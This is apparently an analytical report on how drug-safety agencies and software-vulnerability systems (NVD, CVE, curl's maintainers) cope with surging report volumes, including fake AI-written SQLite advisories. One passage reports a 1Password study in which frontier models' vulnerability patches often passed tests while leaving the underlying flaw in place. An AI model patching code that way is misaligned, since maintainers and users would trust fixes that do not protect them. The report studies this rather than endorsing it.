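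Three signals from 407 pairs is a precision of 0.7%, lower than either method achieved for single drugs. The exercise still wasn't a failure, since interactions are harder to establish and few agencies were looking for them this way. But Hult and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how many interactions the filters removed. They call their limit of 30 reports per combination arbitrary and say it will miss signals.

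The Uppsala Monitoring Centre also reviewed only a small share of its screening results when it looked for drug reactions in children. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* reports that screening produced 55,108 combinations of a drug, a reaction and an age group. Staff reviewed 472 of them, less than 1%, and sent 27 for in-depth assessment.

### Earlier, later or never

An agency can get some idea of what its statistical screening misses by testing it on harms the agency already knows about. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) did this for 191 products. Between September 2003 and March 2007, their official product information gained 532 adverse reactions, of which 405 were on a list of medically important events. EMA then ran a statistical screen over the old reports to find out when the screen would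 have flagged each reaction.

The screen used the proportional reporting ratio, which is similar to the reporting odds ratio. This is the share of a drug's reports that name a reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. For drug X in the earlier example, that is 4% divided by about 1%, or roughly 4.

| When the screen would have flagged the reaction | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than the usual methods | 217 | 54% |
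| Later than the usual methods | 79 | 20% |
| Not during the study period | 109 | 27% |

The screen detected 217 reactions early, by an average of 2.45 years, which is a long time for patients to go on taking a drug without a warning. The added workload was moderate, since the screen flagged 1,561 pairs that would have needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for each early detection.

This does not show that EMA's screen was more efficient than vigiRank, which required 32 initial assessments per signal, because EMA and Uppsala counted successes differently. EMA counted every early detection of a harm that eventually reached the product information, while Uppsala counted only the new signals that its experts decided to publish within 15 months.

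The screen flagged 188 important reactions late or not at all. A review found a clear explanation for 111 of them and none for the other 77. EMA concluded that statistics should supplement, not replace, established methods such as reading individual cases and following the medical literature. The study could test the screen only against harms that someone had eventually found, so the 405 harms don't include any that both the statistics and the clinicians missed.

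### Deadlines in the UK

Once staff decide that an issue is real enough to pursue, they must decide how fast to pursue it. Britain's MHRA used to settle this by discussion at a weekly meeting. In 2007 it began testing a scoring system to make the decisions more consistent.

The system has 16 yes-or-no questions, four in each of four categories: the strength of the evidence, the possible effect on public health, the agency's legal obligations, and public perceptions. A yes earns between one and four points, depending on the question. The total sets a deadline for action.

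| Points | Priority | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Standard | 12 months |
| 6–13 | Increased | 6 months |
| 14 or more | Top | 3 months |

Staff make one correction to the score, halving it if the harm is already known and the proposed action is unlikely to change what doctors prescribe. Without this rule, routine paperwork would often outrank new dangers, because a known harm has plenty of evidence behind it. For example, updating a generic drug's leaflet to match the original brand's might score 10 points, and halving that moves the deadline from six months to twelve.

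Because the ranking gives points for public perceptions, a harm can move up the list because people are worried about it, ahead of one that nobody has heard of. One argument for this is that a frightened patient may stop taking a useful drug. Păcurariu notes that European regulators also sometimes prioritize signals likely to attract media attention, so that they can announce the results early.

In a ten-month pilot, the meeting ranked 73 issues before seeing the system's scores, and the rankings matched the scores on 60% of them. The rest differed by only one priority level, and the system's was usually higher. In the first year of routine use, the system's score matched the final decision on 83% of 128 issues. But by then members saw the score before discussing each issue, which may have increased agreement because people tend to go along with a number they have already seen.

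Agreement is a limited test because the MHRA had chosen the points to match the judgment of the same meeting, after an earlier version matched it poorly. The results show that the system reproduces the staff's priorities fairly consistently, but not whether those priorities are right.

### Reading reports one at a time

Statistical screening needs several reports before it can detect anything. The Dutch drug-safety centre, Lareb, therefore also has people read individual reports, and it still finds most of its signals that way. Trained staff first sort incoming reports by hand into those that need clinical review and those that can go straight into the database. Doctors and pharmacists then discuss the interesting reports at a weekly meeting.

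In *Natural language processing for automated triage and prioritization* (2023), Lieber, Gosselt and colleagues trained a model to do this first sorting. They used 49,928 non-vaccine reports from March 2019 to April 2022, 36.5% of which Lareb's assessors had marked as needing clinical review. The model combines 100 decision trees, each of which classifies a report through a series of tests. It uses 175 features, including the drug, the patient's age, the length of the written description and whether it contains any of 33 words that experts consider important.

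Lieber and colleagues say that, on reports held back for testing, the model had a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 86.4%, and classified 84.8% of all reports correctly. The precision and recall probably refer to the reports that *don't* need review, because the three figures then fit together almost exactly. If they referred to the reports that need review, the share classified correctly would be about 91%.

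On that reading, the model would flag about 386 of every 1,000 reports, and 299 of those would need review. It would miss 66 of the 365 reports that needed review. Its precision would be about 78% and its recall about 82%. The model could still be very useful for deciding which reports to read first, but using it to decide which reports to leave unread would be riskier.

The length of the description was one of the most informative features. But when a report interests Lareb's staff, they often ask the sender for more details and add the reply to the same text field, so a long description is partly a result of their interest. Reports that have just arrived don't have these added details, so the model may do worse on them than it did in the test.

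Lieber and colleagues point out that Lareb could adjust the cut-off to its workload. If reports increase and staff numbers don't, reviewers could read only the reports with very high scores. This would keep the queue manageable, but each increase in the cut-off would also lower recall, and reviewers couldn't detect the drop by looking at the queue.

### The vaccine surge

The largest recent test of these systems was a surge of reports from people in 2021, when governments gave new COVID-19 vaccines to much of the population within months and encouraged people to report side effects. Sweden's medicines agency received 99,211 reports that year, about twelve times its usual number. Australia, whose regulator had strongly promoted reporting, received 111,348 about COVID-19 vaccines alone (Glover, Deng and colleagues, 2024).

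Lareb received 184,411 reports about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, nearly four times the 49,928 non-vaccine reports in Lieber and colleagues' three years of data. *Optimizing Safety Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccines at the National Pharmacovigilance Centre Lareb* (2022) describes an online form designed for these vaccines and software that could process a report without human help if the report described only common, known reactions. Staff sorted the remaining reports every day.

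| How Lareb handled the report | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic processing | 33.1% | 61,000 |
| Low priority | 62.7% | 115,600 |
| High priority | 4.2% | 7,700 |

About 21 reports a day were high-priority. They went to doctors and pharmacists with expertise in vaccines, who were also responsible for finding signals, while a separate team handled the low-priority reports. Lareb processed 99.9% of the reports by the European deadline and sent out 27 signals and news stories about the vaccines.

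Software processed a smaller share of reports as the year went on. Lareb had received 75,840 reports by 1 June and processed 48.3% of them automatically, according to *Managing Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs) Following COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*. If the two sets of figures count reports in the same way, the automatic share for the rest of the year was about 22%, and staff had to handle more than twice as many reports in the last seven months as in the first five.

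Meeting the deadline shows that reports moved through the system quickly, but not that reviewers noticed everything important in them. There is some evidence that reviewers can spot important cases. Lieber and colleagues mention that individual cases led to the discovery of a rare clotting disorder after certain COVID-19 vaccines, even though most reports that year concerned familiar reactions.

The surge was also unusually easy to sort, because it involved a handful of products and most of the reports described the same well-known, minor reactions. If a similar increase were spread across thousands of medicines, an agency could safely file far fewer reports unread, and it would be harder to design a form for them.

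### Has AI brought in more reports?

Europe showed no sign of an AI-driven surge in reports by the end of 2025. EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports about marketed medicines that year, only 0.5% more than in 2024, according to EMA. The agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, 4% fewer than the year before. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, including some from national agencies. It had assessed 71 in 2024, according to the Japanese health institute NIHS's summary of EMA's work.

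The total could stay flat while some kinds of report increased and others decreased. For instance, reports of non-serious reactions fell by 5%, so other kinds must have increased. But an increase like the one at Elastic, which received more reports in six months than in the previous two years, would be hard to miss.

Incentives probably explain much of the difference. Someone who finds a software flaw may earn a bounty, and a scientist needs publications, but a patient gains almost nothing by inventing a side effect. Growth in reports is more likely to come from drug companies, which must report the suspected reactions they learn of and could use AI to find many more of them in medical literature, patient forums or customer messages. Many of those findings could be correct, as with better detection of software flaws.

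EMA has already taken steps to limit repeated work by companies. Since 2015 it has run a service that searches the medical literature on their behalf, so that several companies don't each enter the same published case. The service created about 58,000 cases in its first ten years. In July 2025 the European Commission also dropped the requirement for companies to notify regulators separately of each signal they had validated.

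The clearest uses of automation so far are in processing reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a program called vigiMatch since 2014 to find duplicates. The centre explains that vigiMatch compares two reports field by field, adds points where they match, subtracts points where they differ, and flags the pair if the total is high enough. In December 2025, EMA introduced new software for detecting signals, initially for its own staff and a few national agencies. The agency says its use of AI moved that year from "exploration to practical application", but that describes all its work, not just side-effect reports.

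If AI-written reports become common, they could make the triage models less reliable before their volume overwhelms the staff. Both vigiRank and Lareb's model treat a long or complete report as a sign that a case deserves attention, which made sense when detail took effort. Lareb's data end in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. An AI assistant can now fill in every field and add a fluent account of a mild headache, and that report may then rank above a doctor's hurried note about a patient with liver failure.

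## What happened when software flaws outran the National Vulnerability Database?

Reports of software flaws have grown much faster than reports of side effects. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the NVD and tried for nearly two decades to analyse every publicly listed flaw, but it fell behind in 2024. Since April 2026 it has routinely analysed only the flaws it considers most important.

### How a flaw gets a number

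The public list is called CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and dates from 1999. Each entry has an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that a software maker, a scanning tool and a hospital's IT department can all use the same name for the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the list with funding from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

Someone who finds a flaw requests an identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Most CNAs are software companies, research groups or open-source projects that assign identifiers to flaws in their own area, and MITRE handles software that no other CNA covers. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, staff use a decision tree to decide whether a claim belongs on the CVE list, and counting rules to decide whether it needs one identifier or several. The entry must give the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected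 code.

The CVE process doesn't require anyone to reproduce a flaw before it goes on the list, though a company that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products will usually confirm them first.

### What the analysts add

The NVD copies each new entry within about an hour. Enrichment then adds the details that users need to decide whether a flaw affects them and how urgently to fix it. The analysts, who are contractors, work only from public information:

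1. They read and label the references that came with the entry, and search the web for more.
2. They assign the flaw to a standard category of programming weakness.
3. They give it a severity score if it doesn't have one.
4. They list the affected products and versions in a form that software can read.
5. A second experienced analyst checks the result.

The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgments about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. For example, the analyst decides whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much data the attacker could read or alter. A score of 9 or more is "critical". The score describes how much harm an attack could do, and other tools estimate how likely an attack is.

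People often disagree about these judgments. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), pairs of cybersecurity specialists scored 69 flaws and gave identical answers for only 12% of them. A pair had to agree on all eight judgments to count as a match, so the 12% figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If two people agreed on each judgment 77% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all eight only 12% of the time. NVD analysts get several months of training, which should make them more consistent.

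The product list takes the most time. Together with scoring, it accounts for about 80% of the work. Analysts have to match each product to a dictionary of standard names and add any missing names, often by hand. A company's scanner can then compare the list with the software on the company's computers. If the list is missing, a scanner that relies on the NVD may not warn the company about the flaw.

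CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, of flaws that attackers have already used. Federal civilian agencies normally have two weeks to fix a listed flaw, but CISA can allow less. On 23 November 2026, it added a flaw with a severity score of 9.3 in Mail Assure, an email security service. Agencies had until Thanksgiving, three days later, to fix it (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform*).

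### A lapsed contract

The NVD generally kept up with new flaws until February 2024, when the contract for its analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had reserved that contract for small businesses, and in January 2021 a larger company had bought the contractor. Managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement. They signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

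The NVD was also short of money. CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half of the NVD's funding, and nothing in 2024. The inspector general reports that the responsible division chief was unwilling to ask for more money. NIST disputes this, saying that the division did ask and that one-time payments of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025 covered only part of the gap.

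In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 flaws were waiting at the start of June. To clear them in four months, analysts would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month, 3,250 from the backlog and almost 3,000 new ones. Through the end of 2025, they never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed about 5,300 a month, so NIST could not have kept its promise.

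In April 2024, more than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress to complain that NIST wasn't explaining what had gone wrong with the NVD. When the inspector general later surveyed the signatories, 75% of respondents said they relied on the NVD less than before, but 80% agreed that it still provided unique data. Other users may have been more satisfied, since everyone surveyed had signed the complaint.

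### Two agencies doing the same work

CISA started an enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. It did nearly all the same tasks as the NVD, with the same contractor, so it could have taken over much of the NIST analysts' work. But the NVD's software couldn't show who had supplied each piece of data, and NIST didn't want to publish CISA's work as if its own analysts had done it. NIST finished the necessary changes in March 2025.

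The two teams often analysed the same flaw. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 duplicated tasks by the end of 2025, which cost NIST about $200,000. In December 2024 CISA stopped listing affected products, partly because it took so long. The NVD was then the only federal source of these lists, which take longer to produce than the rest of the data.

The CVE list, which supplies the entries that the NVD enriches, nearly lost its funding in April 2025. MITRE warned that its government contract to run the programme was about to expire, and CISA extended the contract at the last moment.

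NIST (2026) reports that the NVD enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But 48,171 new ones appeared that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so the NVD fell about 6,000 further behind. By the end of 2025, its backlog exceeded 27,000.

### The policy of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. The NVD still lists every CVE, but it now gives priority to three groups:

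- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog, which it aims to enrich within one business day of their addition
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

The last group covers software with special privileges on a computer, direct access to networks or computing resources, control over access to data or industrial equipment, or a role in establishing trust. A flaw in a password manager or a firewall could qualify, even if no federal agency uses the product.

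Other flaws get the label "Not Scheduled". NIST's *Vulnerability Status* explains that such a flaw may be outside the database's scope or lack priority because of limited resources. The label doesn't mean anyone has judged the flaw harmless. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may not catch every flaw with a potentially high impact.

NIST also gave this label to all flaws in the backlog that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026. This made the queue much shorter, although nobody had analysed the flaws that left it. The security blogger Jericho tracked the database's daily counts over the following weeks and called the changes a shell game in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability* (2026). The criticism is partly fair, because a flaw that nobody has assessed is still part of the backlog whatever its label. But users can see from the label that they shouldn't wait for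 an analysis that may never come, which is more useful to them than another missed deadline. NIST says the backlog contained no KEV flaws because it had always put those first, although the inspector general found that NIST had enriched about a third of them late.

At the same time, NIST stopped routinely calculating its own severity scores for flaws that the CNA had already scored. Nearly 80% of CNAs were supplying scores by August 2025. The inspector general estimated that cutting back on scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. The main argument for rescoring was that a company might underrate flaws in its own products, but NIST gave the inspector general no evidence that this was happening. Analysts can still step in when a score clearly conflicts with the public facts.

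Anyone who thinks NIST has wrongly left a flaw unscheduled can email the agency and ask for enrichment. Users can also write to the same address to request a new score or a fresh review of an entry that has changed. NIST reviews these requests and schedules the work "as resources allow", with no deadline. This is another fire alarm, and it depends on a user noticing that an unanalysed flaw matters. A large bank with its own security team can do that more easily than a small clinic that relied on the NVD for that information.

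### Growth with and without AI

NIST says it adopted the new policy because submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. That figure is probably a mistake. The CVE programme published about 18,300 flaws in 2020, and its 2025 total was 263% of that number, an increase of 163%.

Most of this growth came before AI tools were finding flaws in large numbers. The yearly total nearly tripled between 2016 and 2020 and reached about 40,000 by 2024, partly because more organisations were assigning identifiers. The Linux kernel project, for instance, became a CNA in February 2024 and assigns one to almost any bug fix that might affect security.

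The backlog started when the analysts stopped work. New flaws were then arriving at about 3,000 a month, fewer than the NVD enriched in an average month of 2025. NIST's lawyers nevertheless complained that the inspector general had ignored AI. They pointed out that the contract had lapsed just as AI use was spreading and discoveries were multiplying.

AI is a better explanation for the surge in 2026. Submissions in the first three months were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 CVEs for the year, without allowing for new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos that could find flaws on a large scale. The French technology site Clubic reported in November, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the total had passed 100,000 by the middle of the month. Its figures came from the security firm VulnCheck, which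 attributes most of the surge to AI.

Gamblin's forecast allows a rough check of that claim. At the pace up to mid-November, 2026 would end with about 114,000 flaws, 66,000 more than 2025. Gamblin expected an increase of 22,000 without the new models, so AI might explain the other 44,000, or two-thirds of the increase. But the forecast could have been too low for other reasons, and the growth Gamblin expected may include some AI discoveries.

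| | Flaws per month |
|---|---|
| NVD enrichment, 2025 average | 3,500 |
| NVD capacity in mid-2024 with a fully trained team, as the inspector general estimated | 5,300 |
| New CVEs, 2025 average | 4,000 |
| New CVEs, January to mid-November 2026 | 9,500 |

If flaws keep arriving at the 2026 rate, even a full team working at the estimated capacity would fall another 4,200 behind every month. AI may also make each flaw slower to process. Harold Booth of NIST said in April that language-model discovery tools were largely responsible for an increase in the number of product names, which analysts need for the slowest part of enrichment.

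VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. That share comes to about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025. If the NVD's analysts knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, they could enrich those 1,400 in less than two weeks at their 2025 pace.

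### Fifty-four invented flaws

Some of the new entries described flaws that didn't exist. In late July 2026, somebody used a new account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to publish 55 security advisories. Many were about SQLite, a small database program that runs inside most phones and web browsers. Dozens received CVE identifiers, and some had critical severity scores. The software company Red Hat at first gave one the maximum score of 10.

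Afek Berger, a researcher at the security company JFrog, examined six of the SQLite claims in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026). Berger compared each advisory with the source code of the version it named, built that version from the official code and ran the supposed attack with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked, and some weren't valid database commands. One advisory placed its flaw at lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. Another attributed its flaw to a function that SQLite's developers wrote after releasing the version it named. A third listed a later release as fixed, although the file had not changed.

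JFrog's wider audit found that 54 of the 55 advisories were entirely made up and that one described a real bug. Berger concludes that AI wrote them, partly because an AI-text detector flagged them. Such detectors make mistakes, but the comparison with the source code shows that the flaws were false, whether or not AI wrote the advisories.

The claims got through because nobody had to test them before publication. SQLite has no CNA of its own, so MITRE assigned the identifiers. Berger points out that MITRE's public form doesn't verify who is submitting a claim and lets the sender propose a severity score. An email to SQLite's developers might have stopped the whole batch, but Richard Hipp, the lead developer, says in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the project.

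Berger also blames the NVD's collapse in 2024, arguing that its analysts used to catch bad entries. This can't be the whole explanation, because Berger also reports that the NVD quickly rated the flaws critical and that CISA's programme agreed, so these entries were not waiting unread in a backlog. Analysts can score a flaw from its description without testing whether it exists. The score then reflects the damage the flaw would do if the description were true, and someone who invents a flaw can make it sound as severe as they like.

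Outsiders exposed the fake flaws within days. The Linux company SUSE ran many of the entries through Anthropic's Claude, which flagged them as fabricated. JFrog published its analysis on 30 July, and MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch the same day, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). SQLite is so widely used that many companies had a reason to check. Fake flaws in an obscure program might have stayed on the list much longer, and companies whose systems automatically open a repair job for each critical flaw would have spent time on them.

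SQLite could prevent a repeat by becoming a CNA and numbering its own flaws, as curl did in 2024. When someone on the project's forum suggested this, Hipp looked at the procedure and replied, "I think I have enough process in my life already". This safeguard would be imperfect too, because it would give the project more control over which claims against its own software reach the list.

### Plans to modernize the NVD

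On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernize the database, with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October. It asked which parts of vulnerability management AI could automate and which should stay under human review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) adds that NIST asked whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores were good enough.

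In a public response reported in Poireault (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra welcomed AI for finding obscure flaws but would not yet trust it to fix critical systems without human involvement. His warning has limited bearing on the NVD, which describes flaws but does not fix them. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a response from disclosure advocates, calls for the new design to include the programmes through which researchers report flaws to software makers.

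NIST had already started automating some of the work. *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment, and in September NIST held a webinar on using AI agents for the same job. Automation could help most with the product lists. It would not by itself stop invented flaws, because a program that trusts the advisory can make the same mistake as a person who does, and make it faster. SUSE's experience suggests that AI can catch invented flaws if asked to check whether the claim is true.

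### The dispute over Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, is meant to help at an earlier stage. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and it opened in mid-July under the Treasury, with CISA helping to run it. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate their scans, check and deduplicate the flaws they find, and help get the most dangerous ones fixed first. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in flaws and setting priorities.

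A month later, experts who spoke to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about whether it was needed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships under Trump. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, thought the government could usefully tell people which flaws matter and what to do about them. He also thought that worries about checking AI reports were "probably a bit outdated", because organisations using the best models had become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. That may be true of those organisations, but the SQLite inventions had appeared less than three weeks earlier, and people who send in false reports don't have to use the best models or check anything.

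Katie Moussouris, who founded the consultancy Luta Security and helped write the international standards for handling flaws, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if the government funded and ran it well. But reports go to the CERT Coordination Center, a small team at Carnegie Mellon University that she said couldn't afford enough analysts. The university plans to have software analyse and rank the reports before the team sees them. If the team doesn't grow, reports could still wait weeks or months.

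Moussouris also warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target for hackers. The clearinghouse can only coordinate its own participants, and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like and sending the results straight to software makers. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* adds that no central body can set a single order of repairs that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

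Several of these critics have a stake in the outcome. Chainguard runs Athena, one of three private coordination projects that overlap with Gold Eagle, and Luta Security sells advice on handling flaws. But their concern about staffing fits what happened at the NVD, where NIST set a target without enough analysts to meet it.

Even if Gold Eagle works well, it won't shorten the NVD's queue, because it handles flaws mostly before they become public, and many of those it confirms will later need a CVE identifier and enrichment. Its benefit would have to be faster repairs. Moussouris therefore urged the government to start measuring repair rates and times immediately, because without figures from before the programme, nobody will be able to tell whether it helped.

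## What happens to the people who must confirm and fix each flaw?

Maintainers, the programmers who look after a piece of software, have to confirm that a reported flaw exists, judge how serious it is, write a fix and explain it to users. In open-source projects, most maintainers are volunteers.

The best-documented case is curl, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written publicly about the work all year. Stenberg (2026) says in *The pressure* that curl has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment. Its security team has seven members.

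### Paying for false reports

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported security flaws, with help from HackerOne, which runs such bounty programmes. Six years later the team was getting three or four reports a week. Stenberg estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. At about 180 reports a year, that is at most nine real flaws, and the team had to review about 170 other reports to find them.

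The curl project stopped paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The project also moved its security reports to GitHub, but this worked badly, and it returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

Fewer reports came in at first, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it was too early to say why, since the change of website might have put people off for a while. Some invented reports still arrived.

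### Accurate reports and more work

From March, curl received almost no invented reports, but the total number of reports rose. By April it was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and the team was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). That rate was the same as or slightly higher than in 2024, before the wave of AI reports. Many of the other reports described real bugs unrelated to security.

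Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main cause, though it may have driven off people who hoped for easy money. Asked on social media what curl had done, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, which curl's decision can't explain.

A real flaw takes far more work to handle than an invented one. Someone has to verify the claim, assess how much it matters, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code and write a public advisory, all while corresponding with the reporter and the rest of the team. An invented report only needs verifying. By late May, the number of reports curl received had doubled to more than one a day. If 15% of them were real, curl would have about 55 vulnerabilities to fix a year, about six times as many as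 in 2025, when it had nine at most.

Stenberg was already working 50-hour weeks, plus a few hours late every night. By May the reports took up almost all of his days, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He wrote that a growing list of possible security holes "takes a mental toll" and that he worried about his teammates.

The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July. Its members went back to reviewing new features and filling gaps in the documentation, which they had neglected for months, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Companies with support contracts could still get help, and no new company bought one. Stenberg took this as a sign that commercial users weren't worried, though many of them may not have noticed the pause. Nothing obviously went wrong, but he admitted that nobody yet knew whether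 attackers had benefited.

On 15 September the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that the team rated high severity, the first with that rating since October 2023. A malicious server could in theory take control of a program uploading data to it, although a crash was much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A report like that would have had a worse response in July, when Stenberg ignored the one report that reached his private email.

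The release of 14 October fixed the high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones. The following weekend, new reports started arriving at about ten a day and kept coming for days. The release may have prompted some of them. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers give the fixes to AI models to look for similar mistakes elsewhere or flaws in the fixes themselves.

### Minor flaws in public

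That burst led curl to change its policy. Since 26 October, it has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public and kept only those rated high or critical private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions below high severity, so nearly all of this work is now public.

Each public report starts with a label marking it for assessment, and anyone can comment. The maintainers then rate it as low or medium severity, or decide that it isn't a vulnerability. They merge a fix as soon as it works, but the official CVE record comes out only with the next release, which may be several weeks later.

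Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes that outsiders will do some of it. The drawback is that attackers can read about a flaw before most users can install the fix, and the curl project accepts this only for flaws it considers "not terrible".

Someone might also post a serious flaw in public because they think it is minor. Stenberg considers this unlikely, since reporters almost never understate a problem. Their past behavior may be less predictive now that AI often chooses the severity label. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says AI is bad at judging severity, though he adds that human reporters are too.

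The curl team discussed dismissing all low-severity reports. It decided against this because the CVE programme has an appeals process, so if the team refuses to assign an identifier to a real vulnerability, someone else can.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, with a bounty | 3–4 a week | under 5% |
| March to October 2026, mostly accurate reports | more than 1 a day by May; about 10 a day for several days in October | 15–16% in April |
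| From 26 October 2026, minor flaws in public | 45 in one email, plus a few from other people | 11% of the 45 |

### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

In late October curl signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's AI to search open-source projects for flaws. Early on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one marked medium severity and the rest low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which nobody at curl had yet analysed two weeks later. Stenberg posted the 45 reports over several days to soften the impact on the team. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's initial verdicts.

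| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real bugs, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, which is what the email had called them.

A bug is a vulnerability only if someone could use it to do harm. In June, curl fixed a vulnerability involving web addresses with an extra dot at the end. The dot let a website set a cookie for a whole domain ending such as "co.uk", which curl is supposed to prevent because unrelated sites share that ending. Many of the bugs that AI finds, however, need a bizarre sequence of options that no real program is likely to use. Others cause a failure every time, so a programmer would notice straight away. In such reports, the behaviour described can be real without being a vulnerability.

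An AI model can run the code to show that a bug exists. Whether the bug endangers anybody depends on how people use curl, which is much harder to learn from the code alone.

The 45 reports came with reproducers, which are scripts or programs that trigger the problem. These saved the maintainers work because, as Stenberg explains, they need a reproducer to confirm and understand the bug and later to test the fix, and have to write one if the reporter doesn't. But the maintainers still had to decide whether the problem in each report mattered.

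Many reports included a patch, and a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study an overlong report and write the fix. One report was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it described. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unresolved.

AI patches can also fail in ways that are harder to spot. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities under varying conditions. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The cases were deliberately hard, and newer models have since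 replaced both of those tested. Even so, a maintainer can't safely merge a patch just because the reproducer stops working.

The 11% also reflects curl's rising threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier, so the figure is hard to compare with April's 15–16%. The stricter threshold probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because 80% of these reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with only about 43% of the other reports in 2026.

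Stenberg's reason for the stricter rule is that a CVE makes work for many people besides curl's maintainers. Companies that use the program have to find out whether the flaw affects them, and the NVD gets another entry. If the flaw could never realistically hurt anyone, this work protects nobody. But overloaded maintainers also have an incentive to decide that a flaw doesn't count. The public process offers some protection because anyone can see and dispute a verdict, and verdicts do seem to change. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted six confirmed flaws when curl had posted only 34 of the reports, but the later total for all 45 was five.

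Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But Anthropic's scanner had also found the high-severity flaw in September, before curl signed up, so ignoring its reports would be risky.

AI findings are much easier to handle when skilled people come with them, as the security company Aisle's work on curl shows. Its engineers ran AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. They also wrote several dozen of curl's code changes. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg praises the arrangement without reservation.

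### Linux and the duplicates

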